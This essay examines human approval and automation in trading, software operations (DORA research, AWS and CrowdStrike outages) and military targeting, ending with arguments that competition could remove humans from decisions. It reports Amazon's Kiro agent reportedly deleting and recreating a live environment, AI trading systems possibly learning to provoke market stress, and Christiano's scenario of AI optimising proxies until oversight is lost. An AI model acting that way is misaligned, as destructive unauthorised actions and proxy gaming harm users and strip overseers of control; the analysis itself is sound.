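Conventional trading algorithms follow instructions that a firm can test in advance, although Knight did not test its own well. An AI agent may choose its own steps. In its December 2025 annual oversight report, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers, warned that AI agents might act without human approval or go beyond what users had authorised. It suggested that firms consider where to keep a human in the loop, how to record what agents do and how to restrict their actions. FINRA did not create new legal requirements in the report or specify which trades a person should approve.

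The market access rule still covers a broker's orders when an AI agent generates them. An agent that typed 58 million into the wrong field would be subject to the same hard limits as a human trader. It could also read all 711 warnings, but it might not respond sensibly to them.

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee was more concerned about how AI trading systems might behave together. Systems built on similar models or data could take similar positions and sell at the same time. The committee also said a system might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, without anyone intending this. A broker's own limits might not catch either problem, because they apply to one firm at a time. Market-wide pauses could interrupt the selling, but systems that responded in the same way to the same information might start selling again when the market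 reopened.

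## Software operations, 2010s to 2026

Many organisations tried to prevent mistakes like Knight Capital's installation error with a change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists who meet regularly, often once a week, to approve changes to live computer systems. A team that wants to make a change describes it in writing, with the risks and a plan for undoing it. The board can approve the change, refuse it, or move it to another night if it clashes with another team's.

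*Streamlining change approval*, guidance from Google's DORA research programme, gives two reasons for requiring approval for software changes: to make changes less risky and to satisfy regulators, who often require someone other than a change's author to approve it so that nobody controls the whole process alone.

### The weekly meeting

A board that met weekly to approve changes suited software that changed a few times a year. During the 2010s many companies adopted continuous deployment, in which each small change goes live as soon as it passes automatic tests. They also split large programs into services maintained by separate teams, so a single new feature might need changes from several teams. Large organisations often make dozens or even hundreds of changes a day, according to *Optimizing change management (phase 3)*. That is too many for a weekly meeting. A two-hour meeting allows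 six minutes per change if there are 20 changes a week, but only about 14 seconds if there are 100 every working day.

The wait grows when teams depend on each other's changes. A change that is ready at a random moment waits three and a half days on average for a weekly board meeting. Suppose a feature needs changes from four teams, and each team needs a few days to finish its part after the previous part goes live. Each part after the first then has to wait for the following week's meeting, so the feature takes 24.5 days on average to get through the board, even if the board approves everything. IT Revolution's *DevOps and CAB* (2023) reports that the restaurant chain Wendy's, working with Google Cloud, identified its board as the main constraint on delivering software.

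Some boards approved nearly everything. *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (sysdesign-wiki, 2023) summarises a study in which the FCA, the British conduct regulator, examined about a million changes. Boards approved more than 90% of major changes, and some firms rejected none in 2019. These figures alone don't prove that approval was a formality, but a board that rejects nothing for a year will find it hard to show that its reviews are useful.

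The same article cites an outage at the Swedish bank Swedbank, where the regulator found that none of the bank's controls had caught "the deviation". That wording suggests that staff departed from the approval process. If so, the outage shows that people could get around the process, but it is little evidence of how well the process worked when they followed it.

### What the DORA surveys found

The best-known evidence against change boards comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment). *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) found that teams that needed approval from outside the team delivered changes more slowly, released less often and took longer to restore service after a failure. Outside approval had no correlation with the change fail rate, the share of releases that cause trouble and need a fix. The book calls outside approval "worse than having no change approval process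 at all", in a passage that Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* reprints.

Their data came from four annual surveys between 2014 and 2017, with more than 23,000 responses from over 2,000 organisations. According to *The Data for the Project*, study-notes-dge's notes on the book, the researchers recruited people through mailing lists and social media and encouraged them to invite others. This was a practical choice, since there is no complete list of software professionals from which to draw a random sample. However, this method probably favoured supporters of DevOps, a movement that brings developers and operations staff together and encourages frequent releases. Many of these supporters would already have disliked change boards. Respondents also reported on their own organisations, so the results depend on how well they knew their failure rates.

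A correlation also cannot show that boards cause delays. Companies with old, fragile systems may have both slow releases and cautious managers, and some companies create boards because they have had serious failures. If boards brought unusually failure-prone companies down to the average failure rate, a survey would find no difference between companies with boards and those without.

The *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019) again found no evidence that more formal approval went with fewer failures. It also found support for the explanation that extra approvals could do harm by slowing releases, which leads teams to release changes in larger batches that have a bigger effect on the live system. If, for example, one change in 50 contains a fault, a release with a single change fails 2% of the time, but a release with 50 changes fails about 64% of the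 time, and the team has to work out which change was responsible.

Change fail rate is a flawed measure of how well boards catch faults, because it also rises with the number of changes in each release. By the same arithmetic, if a board caught half of all faulty changes but led teams to release 50 changes at a time, about 39% of releases would still fail. The company would let through half as many faults as a company that had no board and released changes one at a time, yet its change fail rate would be about 20 times as high. The surveys are therefore better evidence that boards are slow than that they catch no faults.

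DORA's guidance still relies on the 2019 result. In its tenth report, DORA (2024) supplemented its survey with in-depth interviews. Interviews can help explain a correlation but don't replace a controlled comparison. Forrester's *The New Change Management* describes separate research in which effective change management correlated strongly with availability, but sending every change to a board regardless of risk did not correlate with better availability or fewer failures. The two sets of results are consistent if the benefit comes from giving risky changes more attention than routine ones.

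DORA recommends keeping human approval by having a colleague review each change when the author submits the code. Automatic tests would catch errors, and monitoring would detect problems early. This review satisfies the rule that someone else must approve, and a close colleague is more likely than a distant manager to understand the change. The board would still help teams coordinate and would decide business questions, such as whether an earlier launch is worth a higher risk. DORA also found that teams performed better when they understood how to get a change approved.

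### An outage caused by automation

Some changes happen too often for a colleague to review them. DynamoDB, a database service from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, has hundreds of thousands of records in the DNS, the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses. Software updates these records as machines fail or new ones come into service. On the night of 19 October 2025, the software deleted every address for DynamoDB's main entry point in northern Virginia. The outage disrupted Zoom, Venmo, Snapchat and Reddit, among others. University of Colorado Boulder's *AWS down* (2025) cites Reuters as calling it the biggest internet disruption since the 2024 failure at the security company CrowdStrike.

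AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the disruption happened. A program called the Planner writes plans for distributing traffic among machines, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply them independently. Before an Enactor applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. That night, one Enactor passed the check and then ran into unusually long delays, during which a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones. The first Enactor then overwrote the newer plan with its outdated one, which the second promptly deleted. This left the service with no addresses, and the software could not repair the damage without human help.

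The Enactor's check was correct when it ran but out of date by the time the Enactor acted on it. A human sign-off can become outdated in the same way. Checking again at the moment of the update, or refusing to delete a plan still in use, would probably have prevented the outage and added almost no delay.

Engineers restored the addresses after a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted more than 14. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had a backlog too large to clear, and AWS had no procedure for this. Engineers tried several remedies before they began restarting parts of the system at 4:14 a.m. They had to handle a problem the automation's designers had not foreseen, as Bainbridge had warned.

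AWS's automatic health checks then made matters worse. Machines that fail a check are taken out of service, and some healthy, newly started machines failed because their network settings had not yet reached them. The repeated failures overloaded the checking system and triggered an automatic response that removed working capacity. Engineers turned that response off at 9:36 a.m., which resolved the connection errors. AWS later disabled the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it could fix them. It also announced a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer, which spreads traffic across machines, can remove when health checks fail.

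### Amazon's Kiro outage

Two months later AWS had a much smaller outage. Four people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's report. Amazon blamed user error, and GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* gives more of the company's response.

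| Disputed point | *Financial Times* report | Amazon's position |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Engineers let the AI tool act without intervening | A misconfigured role gave the engineer broader permissions than expected |
| Approval | No second person had to approve the changes, though one normally would | By default, Kiro asks its user for authorization before acting |
| Extent | A 13-hour interruption to a customer-facing system | One cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
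| A second outage | Another Amazon AI tool, Q Developer, played a part | The event took place outside AWS |

According to the newspaper, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. Amazon says that this engineer's permissions were too broad. On either account, one engineer and an AI agent could change a live system without anyone else's approval. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand, which is a good reason to enforce a second person's approval in software, whatever tool the engineer uses. After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

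Amazon's point about Kiro's default setting concerns permission prompts, which go to the engineer who gave the agent its task, whereas peer review brings in someone else. It is not publicly known whether the engineer had turned the prompts off or approved the action. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a live environment.

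TechTarget also cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool. Although 96% did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, only 48% always checked it before committing. James Andersen, an industry analyst, told TechTarget that developers under pressure to deliver faster were giving AI too much freedom.

### The dispute over senior sign-off

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept customers from checking out for about six hours. Rogelberg (2026), in *Proceed with caution*, describes a *Financial Times* report about an email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president. According to the report, junior and mid-level engineers would need more senior engineers to sign off on their AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Rogelberg that it had no such requirement, and issued a public correction saying that reports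 of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false.

Other reports suggest that managers did want more checks. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that CNBC obtained documents in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. He also acknowledged that the company had not fully established safeguards for generative AI. The *Financial Times* reported that someone had deleted a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" from a document before the meeting about the outages.

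Amazon says none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. By this account, a person was in the loop and accepted the tool's mistake. A senior engineer might have known that the wiki was out of date.

However, requiring senior approval for every AI-assisted change could recreate the change board's queue. AI tools can produce changes faster than senior engineers can read them, and Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October. DORA warns against responding to outages with heavier approvals. Limiting the requirement to the most critical systems, which is closer to what CNBC described, would hold up fewer people. Forrester analyst Andrew Cornwall predicted in TechTarget that testers overwhelmed by AI-generated code would use AI to keep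 up. AI review would then be part of the solution, but it could also cause new outages.

### CrowdStrike's update, July 2024

At CrowdStrike, software was already approving updates. The company's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers question CrowdStrike exec over July IT outage* (2024). CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but at first people had to repair the crashed machines by hand. About 99% of installations of the affected type were back online by 29 July.

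CrowdStrike released some of its updates in stages, but not this kind. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the difference:

| | Sensor Content | Rapid Response Content |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | Program code, including AI models | Settings that tell the program which behaviour to look for |
| Main checks | Extensive automatic and manual tests | An automatic validator, plus a stress test for each new type of setting |
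| Release | CrowdStrike's own machines, then early adopters, then all customers | All customers at once |
| Customers' control | They could stay one or two versions behind | No comparable option |

CrowdStrike used the faster route to keep up with attackers. It sent out 10 to 12 of these updates a day, Adam Meyers, a senior vice-president at the company, told Congress in the hearing described in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing* (2024). He also said that CrowdStrike had not put them through the same quality checks as code, according to IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024). Even customers who chose to delay new versions of the program could receive the faulty settings.

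CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a new type of setting that had 21 fields, although the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier settings accepted anything in the last field, so the program had never needed the missing value. One of the settings released on 19 July required a particular value there. The validator was built on the wrong assumption that the program would supply all 21 values, so it let the update through. The program then tried to read a value that did not exist. It was running in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so Windows crashed as well.

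CrowdStrike trusted the new settings partly because it had already released four of this type without trouble. But none of those releases had tested the 21st field, so their success didn't show that the check could catch a problem with it.

When the committee's chairman asked whether AI or a person had decided to launch the update, Meyers replied that AI had made no decision and that the release was part of a standard process. He did not name anyone who had approved it. The company had in effect approved the whole class of updates in advance and left software to check each one.

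Requiring a person to approve each update would probably not have prevented the crash. The fault came from a mismatch between the update and code elsewhere, and someone approving ten updates a day would have had little reason to look there. A staged release probably would have contained the fault, because machines crashed the next time Windows sent the program a certain kind of routine notification. If the first stage had included only 1% of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

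The need for speed was also a weak justification for this update. It was meant to gather data on possible new attack methods, and that could probably have waited for a trial on a few machines. CrowdStrike now releases such updates to successively larger groups, checks for problems between stages, and lets customers choose where and when to install them.

### Acting before an attack spreads

Speed is a better reason to skip approval when an attack is under way. After breaking into one computer, an intruder often tries to reach others. Security software can stop a program, disconnect the computer or suspend a user's account without human approval. In *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024), Meyers stressed the importance of deciding and acting faster than the attacker. He warned that attackers were taking less time to get from first entry to their goal, and that generative AI could help less skilled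 people launch more sophisticated attacks.

CrowdStrike's threat report put the average time criminals took to move beyond the first computer at 48 minutes in 2024, and the fastest at 51 seconds. An analyst who approves a response within 20 minutes would usually be quick enough to stop an attack that takes 48 minutes to spread, but would be much too late to keep the fastest attack from spreading. CrowdStrike sells automatic defences, so it has an interest in this argument.

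At the same hearing, Congressman Eric Swalwell (2024) welcomed CrowdStrike's efforts to protect customers from new threats but objected that "speed cannot come at the cost of operability". He recalled that Symantec, another security company, had also crashed computers with a faulty update in 2007.

Whether software should act before anyone approves depends on the cost of a mistake. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *L* the extra loss from waiting for approval during a real attack, and *C* the cost of disconnecting a machine unnecessarily. Acting immediately has the lower expected cost when

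p > C/(C + L).

Suppose waiting would cost $50,000 and disconnecting an office laptop by mistake would cost $200. Software should then act on any alarm with more than about a 0.4% chance of being real. For a server that runs a hospital's records, an unnecessary disconnection might cost $500,000 and waiting $1 million, which raises the threshold to 33%. (These figures are invented.)

The formula treats each alarm separately, but a faulty rule can trigger the same response on thousands of machines at once. Disconnecting all of a company's laptops by mistake could close it for the day, whereas losing one is only a nuisance. Security software could have a limit like the one AWS puts on how much capacity its software can remove, so that it isolates the first few machines on its own and needs a person's approval to isolate more. The limit would have to be higher where an attack could spread to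 many machines within minutes, and lower where a mistaken shutdown could endanger people, as in a hospital.

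## Military targeting and drone groups, 2012 to 2026

American policy does not require a person to approve every strike, even though nobody can undo a mistaken one. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate".

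### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The 2012 definition, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, used the term "human operator". The 2023 text drops the word "human" but defines an operator as a person. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may find and track them and time the shot.

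| Type of weapon | What a person decides | Review by senior officials |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Which target, or specific group of targets, to attack | Not required |
| Autonomous, with an operator who can stop it | When to activate it and whether to intervene | Not required for defending bases, crewed platforms or drones against equipment such as missiles; otherwise generally required |
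| Autonomous, without such an operator | When and where to activate it | Required, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

Whether a weapon needs the senior review depends largely on what counts as a specific group. A particular formation of tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not. An operator who sends drones against the tank column on a certain road has selected the targets, but if the operator sends them to destroy any tank of a given model in a valley, the drones select the targets and the weapon needs the review.

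Three senior officials carry out that review before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. Their checks include the test plans or results, the legal review and the risk to people and things that are not targets. They approve a kind of weapon for a kind of mission, and a substantial change to its software, targets or surroundings requires a new review. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request an operator's input. A commander who activates it is therefore authorizing its attack in advance, within those limits. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

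Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but set no major new limits. A Pentagon official told the outlet that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon.

A larger change may follow from NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. According to DefenseScoop (2026), the memorandum also reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hurried revision could weaken testing and lead to deaths from friendly fire. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians so that the host country would expel American forces.

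The update was still pending on 24 July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described continuing disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

### The "flash war" argument

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 directive. In his book *Army of None* (2018), he described a military equivalent of the 2010 flash crash, which he called a "flash war". In a crisis, two countries' autonomous weapons might interact as trading algorithms do, in ways that nobody intended and faster than people can respond. For example, one side's drone might misread a manoeuvre and fire, the other side's weapons might fire back, and the exchange could spread before either government knew how it began.

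Scharre thought war would be harder to control than a market for two reasons. Rival armies hide their software from each other, so nobody can test beforehand how the two sides' systems will interact. And no referee can halt a battle the way an exchange halts trading. Requiring a person to approve each attack slows only the side that requires it, and that side may fear losing to an opponent that attacks without approval.

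His earlier report, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), argued that the danger from a single army's weapons depends on how much damage they can do before a person regains control. If *n* weapons with a shared fault each hit *r* wrong targets a minute, and stopping them takes *t* minutes, they hit *n* × *r* × *t* wrong targets. For example, 40 drones that each hit one wrong target every ten minutes would hit 20 if stopping them took five minutes. They would hit none if an operator had to approve each strike and recognised the mistake at the first request.

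Nobody has observed a flash war, and the comparison with trading has limits. Unlike a trading order, a missile takes time to arrive, and a ship carries a limited number of them. A government can also choose not to answer the first shot. The comparison fits cyberattacks better, since software can launch them almost instantly and in large numbers. Directive 3000.09 explicitly excludes autonomous cyber capabilities.

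### From the shot to the mission

For years the Pentagon has wanted to link every sensor to every weapon, so that a satellite or drone could find a target and the best-placed ship, aircraft or gun could attack it. When a tank crew fires at something it can see, its commander can look too, but the person who approves a shot in the linked system may be far from both the sensor and the weapon and has to rely on the network's data about the target. The target may also move within minutes, and a weapon waiting for approval cannot be used for anything else. A commander who wants to use the network's speed therefore has a strong reason to decide in advance which kinds of target the network may attack, where and for how long.

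*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software that connects sensors to strikes is itself a weapon system and that the definitions should reflect this. The directive applies only to weapons, so on a plain reading it excludes software that only recommends targets to people. A program that proposes thousands of targets may therefore need no senior approval under this rule, even though a small drone that picks its own target may need approval from three senior officials.

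In October 2016 the US military released 103 small, unarmed Perdix drones from three fighter jets over California, and the drones coordinated their flight among themselves. Scharre's *The Coming Swarm* (2014) describes several ways to coordinate such a group, from a central controller to drones that react to their neighbours. With most of these methods, a person directs the group as a whole. The studies of fan-out help explain this, since one operator could not approve separate decisions for so many drones.

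Such a group is also an example of reciprocal interdependence. When one drone attacks, the others change course to fill the gap, take over its search area or avoid hitting the same target twice. If an operator had to approve each strike, the group's plan would freeze while the operator decided. If the operator approves the whole mission instead, the group can keep adjusting, but the operator can no longer refuse an individual strike unless the design leaves time for a veto.

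Jamming adds to the pressure, because an operator cannot send approval to a drone that has lost its radio link. Russian and Ukrainian forces jam each other's drones heavily, and both have fitted some of their own with software that steers the drone over the last stretch to a target the operator has already picked. The directive would class such a drone as semi-autonomous. The operator still approves a particular target but cannot withdraw that approval once the link is lost.

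### What the Maven Smart System speeds up

People are still involved in most of the strikes that American forces plan at headquarters. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes the steps in planning a strike, following Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, and explains where the Maven Smart System fits. Maven is software from the data company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources. It grew out of Project Maven, which Google worked on to help analysts search video until employee protests led the company to withdraw in 2018.

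| Step | What people do | Maven's reported part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A commander asks for options | No core function |
| 2 | Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places not to strike | Cross-references sources and proposes targets |
| 3 | A specialist matches targets with available weapons | Proposes matches |
| 4 | A lawyer tells the commander about the likely consequences | No core function |
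| 5 | Planners turn the database into a war plan | No core function |
| 6 | Operations staff write orders for the units that will strike | No core function |
| After the strike | Analysts assess the damage | Helps assess it |

Maven thus saves the most time in finding targets and matching them with weapons. The lawyer and the commander don't necessarily work faster, but they receive more proposals in the same time, so they may have to rely more on the earlier steps or leave some targets alone.

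Later steps may speed up too. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, note that planning a day's air sorties takes 72 hours and propose an AI tool to shorten this. They expect the tool to preserve human judgment but accept that it would bring new risks. The main obstacle they found was data locked in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, is one component of Maven. Defense One describes it as an add-on that helps operators work with the other parts and doesn't recommend targets directly. That description may understate Claude's effect, because an interface can greatly speed up a process without choosing any targets. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, in an account from GZERO Media (2026), says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards.

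Defense One also writes that Pentagon policy still requires people to select all targets, but Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons to select targets after a review. Defense One is probably describing how staff plan strikes through Maven.

### Twenty people and 2,000 targets

The best-known figure for Maven comes from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, whose first experiment with it in 2020 went rather badly. By 2022, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 20 people there could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Other equipment also improved over those nineteen years, so AI may not account for all of the gain. The figure measures how much work the team completes, not how well it checks each target.

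The figure for Iran has a more formal source, a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*. Stanley stated that the military had used AI to deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours, an average of about one target every three minutes.

Three minutes per target does not mean three minutes of attention, because many people work at once and staff may have prepared targets long before the war. But the two figures together give an idea of how much the work has changed. Suppose 20 people each work 12 hours a day for four days. They have 960 working hours among them, or about 29 minutes for each of 2,000 targets. A staff of 2,000 would have 48 hours for each. At 5,000 targets a day, the 20 people would have less than three minutes each. (It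 is unclear how many people worked on the Iranian targets.)

Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first and later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets came up. He had little information about why the software had chosen them. This is one person's experience, and accepting a possible target is not the same as ordering a strike on it, but it shows how nominal approval can begin several steps before the commander's decision. A commander who sees that a targeter has accepted a target may conclude that somebody has checked it.

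### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. During the campaign, a Tomahawk missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab, according to Defense One, which cites a *New York Times* report on the Pentagon's preliminary investigation. The school building had once been part of a neighbouring Iranian military base but was fenced off some time between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, and the school became a target.

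Defense One concludes that targeting had become too fast for people to validate the data, in this case by checking the agency's records against those of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery. This inference goes further than the investigation's reported findings. The record had been out of date for at least nine years, so wartime haste cannot explain how the mistake got into it. Haste may explain why nobody caught the mistake before the strike, but only if a slower process would have included checking recent images.

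Slower targeting has failed in the same way. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as an example of mistakes that persist despite large staffs and rigorous procedures. American officials later said their databases had not recorded the embassy's move to a new building three years before the bombing. The error occurred without AI, and several rounds of human review missed it.

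AI's role in the Minab strike remains unknown. Maven probably draws on the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases, so it could have passed on the outdated entry for the school. But the preliminary findings, as reported, do not establish whether Maven proposed the school as a target, whether Claude handled the entry, or how long anyone spent reviewing it. A person who approved the target might have had plenty of time and still relied on that entry.

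Another signature would therefore have helped less than more recent information. Software could hold back any target that nobody had compared with a recent image and let the others proceed. This would delay some strikes but direct reviewers' limited time to the records most likely to be wrong. It would use the machine's speed to check targets as well as find them.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

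The most detailed allegations of nominal approval in targeting concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on a system called Lavender, citing interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that early in the war officers could treat its output almost as an order. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man.

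According to these sources, the army allowed this wide use of Lavender after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system about 90% accurate. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Checking the target's sex would catch few of these mistakes, because it would not show, for instance, that a man had the same name as a militant or had received a militant's old phone.

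The Israeli military denied the central claims, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom forces could attack. It added that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would comply with international law and the military's own rules.

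The two accounts agree that software brought together information about suspected militants, but they disagree about what officers did next. The military's description of its rules does not settle this, because the allegation is that officers kept giving approval but stopped following such rules in substance. The six anonymous officers may not have seen how other units worked. Records of how long each review took and how many targets officers rejected would be much better evidence than either side's statements.

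### Commanders and critics

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads American forces in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that people would always make the final decisions about what to shoot. He said AI can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, which lets his forces act before the enemy can respond. Faster targeting saves lives if it lets them destroy a missile launcher before it fires. Joseph Votel, a retired general who held the same command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left information unused because they had too few analysts. Some of that information might have shown that a building was harmless.

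Stanley applies the argument to the Pentagon as a whole. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, he calls the old way of doing things the riskiest course. All American combatant commands now use Maven, and he wants to extend it to supplies and budgets. He also called the approvals that new software needs before it can run on military networks a bottleneck, and said the department was testing AI to speed them up.

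Commanders also point to their rivals' weapons. Ross Coffman, a retired lieutenant general, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were developing weapons that would fire automatically when they detected movement. Even if he is right, this supports automatic defence against such weapons more than it supports shorter reviews of strikes on buildings. Fixed targets such as schools do not move, so a planned strike on one can often wait for another look.

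David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 Gulf War air campaign, thinks the important distinction is between AI that supports the process of finding and striking targets and AI that controls it. Critics doubt that the distinction holds under pressure. If a commander has no time to examine a recommendation and no other source of information about the target, the software has in practice made the choice. Similarly, Manson is mainly concerned that although commanders still make the final decision, the process beneath it moves so fast that they are losing the ability to verify it.

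Speed can also increase the number of mistakes without making any single decision worse. If 1% of targets are wrong, 200 strikes include two mistakes and 2,000 include twenty. Faster targeting then has to achieve enough to justify the extra deaths, or lower the error rate. Joshi has questioned whether it achieves enough, finding "operational excellence" in the Iran campaign but no clear link between the targets and the aims of the war. A commander who has time only to check for errors may not ask whether a lawful strike is worth making.

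Some of the responsibility has moved to people who are not present. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that the more autonomous a system is, the more its developers' decisions determine the outcome. That supports careful review of the design, as Directive 3000.09 requires, but it doesn't show that a commander can do without current information about a particular target.

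### The Senate's draft rules

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included some of these requirements in its draft of the annual defence policy bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would keep the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard and write the directive's review process into law. Systems would have to let people supervise them, intervene and take manual control. They would also have to keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses.

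These rules describe a person on the loop and would not require anyone to approve each strike. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. The draft largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. That bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, gives the same encouragement and also requires "continuous and rigorous human oversight".

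The records could be the most useful part, because after a strike like the one in Minab, investigators could see what the software had proposed and from which data. The text covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so it might apply to Maven, depending on how the final law defines those systems. The law would also rely heavily on the Pentagon's independent testing office to make sure that systems work in realistic conditions, and the administration has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

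The draft is stricter on nuclear weapons. It would ban the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate one, but it omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would also prohibit using the technology to monitor or target people in the United States.

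On 14 July, a Senate motion to begin debate on the bill won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, as Democrats protested against the war in Iran. The House passed its own version by 216 to 212 on 22 July. Lee (2026) explains in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that House Republicans had also arranged to attach a disputed voting law, which made agreement with the Senate harder. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the Senate had taken no further step by 24 July, and the draft rules had no legal force.

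### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. The Senate committee's draft already included a command for robotic and autonomous systems. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would require the Pentagon to create this command, while Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* describes it as optional.

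For *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) obtained the timetable in the memo, which is dated 30 November. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and for the command to begin initial operations by 1 October. Congress must authorize a new combatant command of this kind. According to the memo, if Congress does not act, the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers.

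The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the drones cost the United States. The mission statement that Vincent quotes does not mention human judgment. Directive 3000.09 would still apply to the command's weapons, but large groups of cheap drones make it less practical to approve strikes one at a time. The command will therefore have to decide, in its training and doctrine, how large an area, how long a period and how many targets a single approval may cover.

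## Predictions that competition would remove humans from decisions, 2019 to 2026

Since 2019, several AI researchers have argued that the pressure that can lead an army or a stock exchange to give up human approvals could spread through whole economies. Companies and governments would hand more and more decisions to AI systems to keep up with their rivals, until people could no longer take back control. Some of these researchers think this could end in human extinction. Their evidence is mostly reasoning, invented stories and comparisons with smaller cases, so it is important to identify which steps in the argument can be tested.

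### Four accounts of losing control

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, began with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. For example, it is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and a program that aims to lower that number may end up suppressing complaints. He expected machine learning to widen this gap, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep whichever improves the measurement. He predicted that people would grow richer for a while and experts would disagree about whether anything was wrong, while a country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

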